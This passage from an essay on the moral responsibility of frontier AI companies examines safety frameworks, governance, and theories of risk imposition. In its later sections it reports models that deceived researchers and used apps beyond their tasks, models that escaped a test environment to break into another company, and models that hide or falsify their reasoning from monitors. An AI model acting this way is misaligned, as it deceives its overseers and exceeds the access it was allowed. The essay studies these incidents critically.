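French looked for a chart of roles and for rules that make a decision count as the company's. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains both. The April 2025 version tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and sets two levels of danger for each. A model is at the High level if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and at the Critical level if it could create a kind of threat with no ready precedent. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

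Before a release, staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to see the most it could do for a criminal. They send the results to a Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for deeper tests, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. If the model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, the group also reads a report on how well they work. The group then recommends release, further testing or stronger protection.

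The chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision. He appoints the group's members and its chair, and he can decide without consulting them. A board committee can review his decisions, and the board can reverse them.

This satisfies French's condition. If Sam Altman approves a model under these rules, OpenAI has released it. But List and Pettit's argument from voting barely applies to a decision that one person makes on advice. It applies better lower in the company, where separate teams test for separate dangers. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work by subject. OpenAI denied this, but said that its leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, wrote that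 no single team now has an overall view of the risks. Divided testing is how Tarn released a model that all three of its team heads thought unsafe. If Jain reads all the teams' findings, one person at OpenAI can still consider them together.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave release decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023 so that trustees with no financial stake in the company would eventually elect most of its directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could still change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The Trust gives Anthropic a check on its founders that Tarn lacked, but electing directors is a slow way to influence a release decision that the company may make in days.

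Google DeepMind raises a different problem, because it is unclear whether the responsible agent is DeepMind or Google. DeepMind's framework of February 2025 left approval to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" and gave councils at both companies as examples. Their leaders also talk about danger differently. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reported that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had publicly compared the risks of AI to climate change, while Google's, Sundar Pichai, had said that the biggest risk could be missing out. If Google can overrule DeepMind on a release, Google is probably the company that owes the duty.

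The institute found that xAI's own communications did not discuss extreme risks, though Musk had warned of them since 2014 and in 2024 put the chance of AI going bad at 10–20%. His warnings are poor evidence of what xAI believes, although they are good evidence of his own beliefs. A founder can be authorised to speak for his company, but Musk gave these warnings in interviews and to senators, and they did not commit xAI's staff to doing anything.

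Other companies also say little in their documents. Saeri, Graham and colleagues coded the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies in *Unmitigated?* (2026). Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. The sample leaves out several frontier developers, including OpenAI, that had not listed their shares.

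### Rules that the companies can rewrite

A safety framework looks like what Pettit calls a pledge, which one can't excuse breaking by saying one changed one's mind. But OpenAI describes its framework as a "living document", and its chief executive decides on amendments the same way he decides on releases.

OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite of its framework tightened some rules. It gave AI self-improvement its own category and required staff to report on safeguards against models that cause harm by themselves, as well as against malicious users. Other changes loosened the framework. OpenAI moved persuasion to its usage policies, and nuclear and radiological dangers to a list of research topics. The new version also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival did, announce the change, and judge that doing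 so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the rival.

One can defend that clause on moral grounds, because withholding a dangerous ability protects fewer people if it is already on the market. But the executive who judges whether the extra risk is meaningful is also accountable for losing customers to the rival, and Tarn's minutes record a rival's launch as the reason for Tarn's own release.

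OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* restored manipulation as a risk category in May 2026. OpenAI wrote the framework to meet Californian and European law, so regulators may deserve the credit. The framework counts a risk as systemic if, for example, a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths in a single incident. OpenAI must write down why it accepts the remaining risk and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning.

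In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It announced the next rewrite on 18 August 2026, when it already had evidence that a model called Astra might be Critical. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it confirmed that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, so it had developed a Critical model before updating the framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company responded by pausing about two weeks of training and putting its largest training run on hold.

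Anthropic has loosened a promise too. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell short, though with exceptions. The October 2024 version, for instance, allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in the February 2026 version, arguing that pausing alone would not make the world safer. This may be true, and a good agent revises its plans when it has reason to. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise, and its exceptions allowed for reckless ones. If a company can withdraw a commitment once it becomes hard to keep, the public can learn from it what the company thinks is right, but much less about what the company will do.

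### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Altman was back within five days, and only one of the directors who had dismissed him remained on the board.

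The board had formal authority to act for OpenAI throughout, so on French's theory, OpenAI dismissed Altman when the board did. The same directors then agreed to his return and to their own departure, so OpenAI also took him back. The staff and Microsoft had no formal role in that decision. They put pressure on the board from outside, much as a bank might force a debtor to sell his house.

Pettit's theory gives a different answer, because it holds that someone speaks for a group only if the members go along with what they say, and nearly all of OpenAI's members had refused to go along with the directors. The directors could still remove Altman, but nobody could rely on what they said OpenAI would do next, because there might have been nobody left to do it. The staff who signed the letter did not speak for the company either, since no rule or settled habit made a staff petition count as OpenAI's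 decision. It seems that for a few days no person or group spoke for OpenAI on this question. That doesn't show that OpenAI was never an agent, because it kept serving customers and paying wages under rules that everyone still followed.

The episode casts doubt on the board's power to reverse a release. If the chief executive approved a dangerous model and the directors overruled him, they would need the staff to obey them. In 2023 the staff were defending a popular leader against a board that had explained itself badly, and many of them stood to gain from a coming sale of their shares. But they might well side with a board that blocked a model they feared. Until a board tries this, outsiders can't tell whether its formal power over OpenAI's chief executive works in practice.

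### A cancelled release

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. In internal tests, the model deceived researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

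This is the best public evidence that a frontier AI company can act on a judgment about safety. It also partly meets the stricter test that Altner took from Wallace, that a moral agent must apply its principles to new situations. The 2025 framework listed deception among the behaviours that could undermine safeguards but set no level at which a release had to stop, so the company had to decide how to respond. Unless OpenAI had by then adopted an internal rule on deception, somebody there recognised that a model that lies to its testers is a reason for caution even without a set threshold.

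OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to cancel the model, since a model that lies and uses apps without permission is also a bad product. Altner's one-dimensional valuer, which always puts its defining aim first, would also have cancelled it if it expected angry customers and lawsuits. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it, so the company made its decision before it could receive any praise. This is slight evidence against a commercial motive, but a company can also have a commercial reason to avoid a scandal before the public knows anything. A more telling case would be a model that customers would love and that endangered only people who had never bought it.

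The motives for the other delays are also unclear. OpenAI slowed its training in August after its models had broken into another company's systems, which gave it legal as well as moral reasons for caution. Anthropic delayed training its next model partly for security, but it also has a commercial reason to stop others from stealing its models. None of this shows that the companies acted for profit alone, and most people's good deeds also leave their motives open to doubt.

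### Limits for every company

The limits on AI's abilities that Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November 2026 would need the agreement of other AI companies. They would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, which is a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its perplexity is

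(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A perplexity of 8 means that a model's uncertainty about the next word is roughly that of a choice among eight equally likely words. Better predictors have lower perplexity.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier". He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests. That would be a bad result for a safety measure, because a model trained this way can learn to get round its safeguards when cheating earns a higher score.

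The exchange is good evidence that both companies can make moral judgments. People authorised to speak for them gave reasons about public danger, and Kaplan answered OpenAI's reasons with his own. It is weak evidence of control, because neither company has yet had to give anything up for a limit that applies only if everyone agrees to it.

OpenAI had made a firmer promise in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop developing any system that posed an unacceptable risk and that it could not sufficiently safeguard. The public can hold the company to this promise because it does not depend on what rivals do. Its weakness is that OpenAI's chief executive decides which risks are "unacceptable". Lehane conceded that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules, and called for laws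 to replace those rules.

### When the staff disagree with the company

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates spoke to the news site Axios. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits before safety. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

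Two dozen sources cannot establish what most of several thousand people think. Even if most of the staff at one of these companies did believe that a model was unsafe, it would not follow, on List and Pettit's theory, that the company believed it.

The chief executive's opinions are a better guide to a company's official position, though not a perfect one. The Future of Life Institute noted that in 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". That November, OpenAI published a statement calling the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic. The two remarks are compatible, but their difference in tone suggests that OpenAI does not always simply adopt Altman's view as its official position.

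The best candidate for a company's own belief is the conclusion its procedure reaches and its staff then act on. For a model on sale, this is the written justification for accepting the risk. An unreleased model can have one too, because OpenAI's 2026 framework also provides for approving models for continued development and internal use. If OpenAI approves a model for its own researchers to use, it believes the model is safe enough for that, even if some of those researchers disagree. OpenAI may not yet have a view on whether the public could use the model safely.

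A company can therefore disagree with its staff without being confused. But an agent must also form beliefs that fit the evidence, and the doubts of the people who test a model are evidence about it. If those doubts never reach the executives, the company's belief is badly founded, whatever procedure produced it. OpenAI gives the doubts a route upwards by letting employees ask for a summary of test results and the advisory group's recommendation, and report suspected violations of the framework. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, which suggests that the route does not always work.

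### What the companies can find out

An agent meets List's information condition if it has the facts it needs or could reasonably get them. In July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. It has since installed monitoring that checks every piece of text a model produces and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, which takes about 20% extra computing. By November it was monitoring all internal use of models with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

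OpenAI's position resembles that of Pettit's carmaker, which said it had no means of making its employees act on its judgment. If OpenAI could install the monitoring in August, it could probably have done so in June, so it met the condition even though it lacked the facts. The next failure may be harder to judge because, according to Mills's sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Extra computing may not reveal what such a model is doing, in which case the company could not reasonably get the facts but would know that it lacked them.

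Morrison and colleagues' account also requires that outsiders be able to complain and get a considered answer, so they need access to the facts. OpenAI's staff investigate reports from users and other outsiders as possible signs of a safety incident. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company also invited four research organisations in November 2026 to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules for settling disputes and publishing results. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman had promised such researchers the same access as an employee, but that the pilot programme looked much more restrictive. Nobody elected the assessors to speak for the public, and although they can tell OpenAI what they think, it is less clear that they can make it answer.

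### A judgment on each condition

| Condition | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides by a recognised procedure | Met | Met | Met, but the agent may be Google | Unknown |
| Has views that are not just its leader's | Partly met | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Can judge right and wrong | Met | Met | Met | Unknown |
| Has the facts or could get them | Partly met | Partly met | Unknown | Unknown |
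| Can hold back for moral reasons | Partly met | Partly met | Unknown | Unknown |
| Can receive and answer complaints | Partly met | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

DeepMind gets credit for moral judgment because in 2025 it twice extended its framework to cover more extreme dangers, including AI that escapes human control. Anthropic's entry on complaints and all of xAI's entries reflect a lack of public evidence, and either company might do better on a closer look. A sceptic about group agents would accept most of the facts behind this table but say that those facts describe Altman, Amodei and their colleagues rather than the companies.

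A lack of public information about whether a company meets the conditions is a poor defence if the company could publish that information. If governments licensed AI companies as List proposes, OpenAI could submit extensive documentation but would face awkward questions about its board. On the public evidence, xAI would have almost nothing to submit.

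## What a duty not to endanger the public requires

Suppose OpenAI or a similar company meets enough of these conditions to owe the public a duty not to endanger it. That duty can't forbid every risk of serious harm, because then a bus company would breach it whenever it ran a bus. We therefore need to know how to measure a risk and what can justify imposing one.

### Whose estimate of the risk counts

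Before the first test of an atomic bomb in July 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them concluded that this was very unlikely, but added that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that more work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead. Häggström (2025) points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that ignition was impossible, but that the people in charge did not know this.

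Whether the test endangered everyone depends on which probability counts. The true chance of ignition was zero, and the physicists believed it was tiny. But their evidence probably justified less confidence than they had, because a long calculation with little experimental support may contain a mistake.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) holds that what a person ought to do depends on the facts rather than on what that person could have known. In *The Realm of Rights* she imagines a man who comes home and flips a light switch, as he always does. Through coincidences nobody could have predicted, this causes a flash of electricity next door that badly burns his neighbour. Thomson says that he ought not to have flipped the switch, although he was not at fault. She argues that if we had known what would happen, it would be weird to say that he ought not to flip it if we warn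 him, but may if we keep quiet.

Someone who knows more than the agent did can reasonably use "ought" to judge an act by its outcome, but a company can't follow a duty that depends on facts nobody has. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) describes an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge before a very heavy load crosses it, despite a 50% risk that it will collapse. If the bridge holds, judging by the outcome implies that she acted rightly, which hardly anyone would accept.

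The best standard for judging the danger is what the evidence supports, including evidence that the company could reasonably have gathered. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, also prefers to treat the probability of harm as relative to evidence. The company's own belief is a worse standard, because a company could then reduce its duties by not looking for evidence. The danger from the model that broke into Hugging Face, for example, would have counted as small because OpenAI underestimated the model.

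How much evidence is enough depends on the stakes. Hansson imagines checking a revolver and saying that he knows it is empty. If someone then pointed it at his head and asked if they could pull the trigger, he would say no. A company may likewise be satisfied with its tests for ordinary purposes but still need better ones before it risks a million lives on them.

### Risks that never become harm

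Suppose someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man, the gun does not fire, and the man never finds out. Nearly everyone thinks this was wrong, but it is hard to say what complaint the man has. If he has none, then an AI company whose models have not yet killed anyone has not wronged the public, however great the risks it took.

One answer is that risk is itself a kind of harm, or at least an interference. John Oberdiek argues that risk diminishes people's autonomy by taking away safe options, even if they never notice. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, describes a drunk driver, Beth, who narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who doesn't notice her. Rowe accepts that Beth plausibly wrongs Adam, but argues that the risk does not harm him. This seems right, at least if risk is relative to evidence, because what Beth had reason to believe about her driving makes no difference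 to how Adam's life goes. Parr and Slavny (2019), in *What's Wrong with Risk?*, reject both the harm account and the autonomy account. They argue that risking a harm is wrong for the same reason that causing it is wrong.

Thomson thinks we have claims against others that they not cause us harm, but she declines to add a claim against being put at risk. In her example, a man clearing his land throws a log onto the highway, and a neighbour who walks there every morning sees it in time. If imposing a risk were enough to infringe a claim, the man might have infringed a claim of everyone who could conceivably have tripped over the log, including someone who was in Hong Kong that day. He also risked no single harm, since a fall might have caused a bruise or a broken neck. Thomson still thinks it is wrong to play Russian roulette on someone, because it imposes a high risk of death without justification,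 but on her view it infringes no claim of the victim's.

If she is right, a company could have a duty not to gamble with people's lives without owing that duty to those people. Smith thinks that roulette has the usual signs of an infringed right: no amount of fun could justify the game, bystanders could use force to stop it, and the state could punish the player. A sceptic can reply that we stop and punish reckless people because they may kill someone next time, and that this game did the sleeper no harm. But that explains why the game was wrong without mentioning the sleeper. It seems more natural to say that the player gambled with the man's life as if he had a right to, and that the man could resent this if he found out. On Piovarchy's account of blame as protest, people could make the same complaint against a company before anyone has died.

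### One release, five tests

Suppose that, on the evidence, Tarn's newest model has a 0.1% chance of helping someone start a pandemic that kills a million people. The model would also speed up medical research enough to save 5,000 lives on average. Everyone in the world is equally exposed to the pandemic, so releasing the model would give each person about a one in eight million risk of dying in it.

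The standard test in professional risk analysis permits a risk if the total expected benefit outweighs the total expected harm. A 0.1% chance of a million deaths amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, so under this test Tarn may release the model if the expected benefit outweighs those deaths.

Hansson objects that expected values are a good guide only when there are enough cases for the total to come out close to the expected value. If compulsory seat belts cut expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 people will actually be saved each year, because there are so many accidents. But a single release either causes the pandemic or doesn't. He also objects that the test ignores who bears the risk. Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in a repairman, who will have a 90% risk of dying, or let the gas out, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours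 a 0.1% risk. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10, but a rational manager might still refuse to send him. Tarn's release would pass the test even if all 5,000 people it saved lived in rich countries.

A right not to be put at risk would protect each person separately, but it could forbid ordinary activities. Smith's example is making toast, which has a minute chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff discuss this difficulty, as does Holm in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*. One solution is to set a threshold of risk below which the right does not apply. According to Hansson, the most commonly proposed thresholds for fatal risks are one in 100,000 and one in a million. Tarn's one in eight million is below both, so under either threshold a release that might kill a million people would infringe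 nobody's right.

Smith takes a similar case from the philosopher David McCarthy. A man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who would then have a one in a thousand risk of harm, or in a river with a million people downstream, who would each have a one in a million risk. A threshold between these two risks favours dumping in the river, even though the chance that somebody downstream will be harmed is nearly two in three.

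McCarthy drops the threshold and holds that every risk infringes a right, but that a good enough reason can justify the infringement. Saving 5,000 lives might justify Tarn's release. But making toast also imposes a risk, so a wish for toast would have to outweigh somebody's rights, which makes rights look weak. McCarthy says that Russian roulette is worse than making toast because the player intends to impose the risk. Smith replies with the case of a man whose toaster is broken. Someone offers him toast if he will play Russian roulette on his neighbour, using a gun picked at random from a huge pile in which only one is loaded. The man has no wish to endanger anyone, but he is hardly better than someone who does. So the fact that Tarn wants to attract customers and not to hurt anyone does little to help its case.

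Smith proposes a right against acts of which harm would be a *normal* result, meaning one that needs no special explanation. If the toaster kills the neighbour, we look for an explanation such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. But a death caused by a gun from the pile needs no special explanation, however large the pile, because one of the guns had to contain the bullet. In Tarn's case, it therefore matters why the risk is only 0.1%. If a pandemic could happen only after several independent safeguards failed, the release is like making toast. If the figure reflects ignorance of what the model can do, the release is more like taking a gun from the pile. Häggström notes that people keep discovering new abilities in frontier models for months after release, which suggests that much of the risk is of the second kind.

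Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk and asks when others may override it. He proposes a fair exchange of risks, in which we may expose someone to a risk only as part of an "equitable" system of risk-taking from which she herself gains. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but all of them get to drive. Requiring only that somebody benefit would let a factory poison its neighbours for the sake of distant customers. Requiring that each person benefit from each risk would be too strict, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's driving. The word "equitable" rules out a society whose lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be alone.

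A farmer in Malawi who will never use Tarn's model could be killed by the pandemic as easily as anyone, and she imposes no comparable risk on Tarn. On Hansson's test, Tarn may release the model only if she gets a fair share of the advantages, for example because the new medicines reach her at a price she can pay. Hansson admits that the test is vague about what counts as a system and when shares are fair. But it explains why we accept the risks of buses, and it gives Tarn a way to make the release more acceptable without cancelling it.

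Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permits the act. The answer depends on whether we ask before or after the release. Before it, each person has a one in eight million risk of dying from it and, if the medicines reach everyone, a chance of about one in 1.6 million of being saved. A principle that permits this would be hard to reject. Afterwards, a million people may be dead, and if the model had offered only convenience, no user's gain could outweigh a victim's complaint. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends judging after the fact as a viable option, but concedes that this seems to prohibit many valuable activities.

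Endörfer thinks compensation can provide a compromise in which society allows a useful but dangerous activity and requires payment for the harm it does. This works for buses, but Tarn could not compensate a million families. Hayenhjelm, in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, argues that it is wrong to risk harm that exceeds what anyone could realistically repair. A pandemic is far beyond that limit, but so is the collapse of a large dam, and most people accept dams.

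Consent would settle the matter if Tarn could get it. Its customers can agree to terms of service, but not on behalf of their neighbours. If everyone had a veto, people could block Tarn's release, but also one another's cars and coal fires, as Hansson points out. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He thinks we have no such elections, and even if America held one, the farmer in Malawi could not vote in it.

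Tarn's release passes the test of expected benefit but fails the test of consent, and its results on the other tests depend on who benefits and why the risk is low. But Tarn has no good reason under any of the tests to impose a risk it could have removed cheaply, because the medicines would save as many people if the model were safer.

### How much a company must spend on safety

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner had been careless in leaving a barge unattended in New York harbour, where it broke loose and sank. He reasoned that a precaution is owed when

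B < P × L,

where B is the burden of taking it, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution only reduces the risk, P has to be the reduction in probability.

Suppose that a $50 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $1 trillion loss from 0.1% to 0.05%. The expected saving is

(0.001 − 0.0005) × $1 trillion = $500 million,

which is ten times the cost, so Tarn owes the safeguard. It would not owe one that did the same for $600 million. After buying the safeguard, Tarn still has to ask whether to release the model at all, because the remaining 0.05% amounts to another $500 million in expected losses. The precaution is now to wait, and the burden is whatever people lose by waiting.

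The answer depends on the probability, which people dispute. If the original risk was 1%, halving it saves $5 billion. If it was 0.001%, halving it saves only $5 million, and Tarn can refuse. The company that estimates the risk is usually the one that would pay for the safeguard, so it has a motive to make the estimate low. But under the formula, Tarn would need evidence that the original risk was below 0.01% to justify refusing this safeguard.

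Extinction poses a different problem. If we value each life at $10 million, within the range American regulators use, the loss of eight billion people comes to $80 quadrillion. A $50 million safeguard would then be worth buying if it reduced the chance of extinction by one in 1.6 billion, and nobody can measure a change that small.

Counting future people greatly increases the number of expected deaths. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths among people alive today, or 10 billion if we count the 10¹⁶ people who the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks could still live on Earth. Some of Bostrom's estimates include people in other galaxies, and on those even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ means trillions of expected deaths. Häggström suspects that crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe. He takes the figure of 8,000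 seriously, but will not declare a risk forbidden based on such a calculation alone.

### What experts think the risk is

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The experts assessed 24 kinds of risk over three rounds using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

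The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% probability of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no new measures. The table gives their average estimates for four of the most severe risks. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems.

| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
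| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Even with such measures, every one of the 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

These figures are not comparable with Tarn's 0.1%, because they cover the whole world for five years and include purely financial disasters. They may also be too high, because the experts rated only risks in their own fields, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though one tournament counted only disasters that killed at least 800 million people.

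Even so, the figures support spending a lot on safety. For dangerous capabilities, the measures reduced the estimated probability by about ten percentage points. If the loss were only $100 billion, Hand's formula would justify spending up to $10 billion on the measures. If the experts overestimated the reduction tenfold, the formula would still justify spending up to $1 billion.

Saeri and colleagues also asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how responsible different groups were for dealing with each risk. Developers of general-purpose AI typically scored 4 or 5, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Members of the public typically scored 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and the users of AI the most vulnerable. The scale combined who ought to act, who is able to, and who contributes to the harm, so a high score doesn't reflect moral duty alone. The researchers also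 did not ask whether a developer's responsibility belongs to the company or to the people in it.

### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström thinks the leading companies are taking risks that nobody could justify. He asks us to imagine sitting in a taxi with our two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding in August 2025 whether to release GPT-5. He thinks Altman's obligation to hold back is even stronger, because nobody knows the probability of disaster, far more is at stake, and Altman, unlike the driver, did not ask the people he might endanger.

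The larger stakes do not clearly support Häggström's argument, because the benefits are larger too. If one of the relatives were having a heart attack, saving five minutes might justify a 1% risk. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month without a catastrophe, but that does not show the release was safe, just as landing the jump would not have shown that the jump was safe.

His argument about repeated risks is stronger. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns that a company could treat this as an allowance for each release. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. Smaller risks add up too. If the industry made fifty releases a year as risky as Tarn's, the chance of at least one such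 pandemic would be about 5% a year.

Häggström puts the current risk of extinction in double digits and notes that Dario Amodei has given a range of 10 to 25%. He holds that developers must show that a model is safe before they release it, and doubts that their tests can show this. No finite set of tests covers everything that users will try. A model might also deceive its testers, or manipulate them before they discover that it can. OpenAI caught GPT-6.1 Astra deceiving its researchers, so testers sometimes detect deception, but nobody can tell how often they miss it.

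It seems fair to put the burden of proof on the people who choose to impose the risk. But if no available test could meet that burden, requiring them to meet it amounts to banning more capable models, and we have to consider what we would lose under a ban.

### The case for going ahead

About 60 million people die every year. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggested that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten. If a year's delay meant failing to prevent 1% of one year's deaths, about 600,000 more people would die. Aaronson adds that humanity faces other extinction risks, and that AI might save us from them.

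This argument is powerful if a model could do no more harm than Tarn's, because 600,000 lives are far more than 1,000 expected deaths. It is much weaker if the model could kill everyone. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, more than thirteen years of such delay would cause. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, so they can't easily rely on the benefits alone.

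They can also argue that less careful developers would take their place. Suppose that Tarn's customers would otherwise use a rival's model, which has a 0.3% chance of causing the same pandemic. If Tarn's release keeps the rival's model off the market, it cuts the risk from 0.3% to 0.1%. That would justify the release, whereas saying that others would do it anyway is at most an excuse for a wrong. But if both models go on sale, the risk rises to about 0.4%.

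The AI industry's history suggests that careful newcomers add to the race. In Häggström's account, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. Distrust of DeepMind then led others to found OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI led to the founding of Anthropic and xAI. A company that justifies taking part by claiming to be more careful than its rivals should be able to point to a rival that has sold less, or adopted better safeguards, because of that company's presence.

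## How an organisation can owe what no single member owes

A company may be able to weigh the danger to strangers and still owe them nothing. Most philosophers accept that *ought implies can*, meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. So a company owes the public a duty only if it can carry it out. And if a single member could do everything the duty requires, there would be little reason to say that the company owes it too.

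### What a team can do

Collins, in *Duties of Group Agents and Group Members*, describes a beach rescue that only a team can perform. One person must fetch the boat and another must direct it, with the right timing. A team that has divided up the parts beforehand can do this, but lifeguards who had never planned together would almost certainly fail, because none would know what the others were about to do. Like Tarn with its engineers, the team cannot control which lifeguard drags the boat to the water, but it can make sure that one of them does. Collins calls this *structural control* and thinks it gives the team enough control to owe a duty.

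She gives two reasons for not treating the organisation's duty as a collection of its members' duties. Suppose a university ought to sell its shares in fossil-fuel companies. First, the university's duty persists as lecturers come and go, although each change alters who has to do what. Second, the university's duty explains why a lecturer there should press for the sale as a member, while her neighbour outside the university has no such duty. An individualist can accept that organised lifeguards achieve more than unorganised ones, but maintain that the lifeguards still do all the rescuing.

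In *Abilities and Obligations*, Collins argues that being able to do something is not enough to give a group a duty to do it. A mob can storm the United States Capitol, and the buyers and sellers in a market can standardise the price of milk, although neither group decides anything as a group. Humanity can probably limit global warming, but Collins denies that it has a duty to do so, because duties guide decisions and humanity has no way of making them. In *The Tripartite Model* (2019), the opening chapter of her book *Group Duties*, she therefore reserves duties for *collectives*, groups with a decision procedure that can take account of moral considerations. People who merely share a goal and are disposed to work together for it, such as conservatives across several countries, form a *coalition*. Any other group is a *combination*. When we say that a coalition or a combination has a duty,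 she thinks, we can only mean that its members have duties.

Collins's earlier argument for this restriction, set out in her *Precis of Group Duties*, was more ambitious. It held that whoever fulfils a duty gains moral worth, that gaining moral worth requires acting for the reasons that justify the act, and that acting for those reasons requires a decision. The first premise is doubtful. A grocer who gives the right change only because he fears getting caught has paid what he owed but deserves no credit for it, and the same is true of a company that installs safeguards only because it fears lawsuits. The argument from guidance does not need that premise. Björnsson's *Group duties without decision-making procedures* challenges the restriction, but the dispute is about loosely organised groups, and a frontier AI company has a decision-making procedure on anyone's account.

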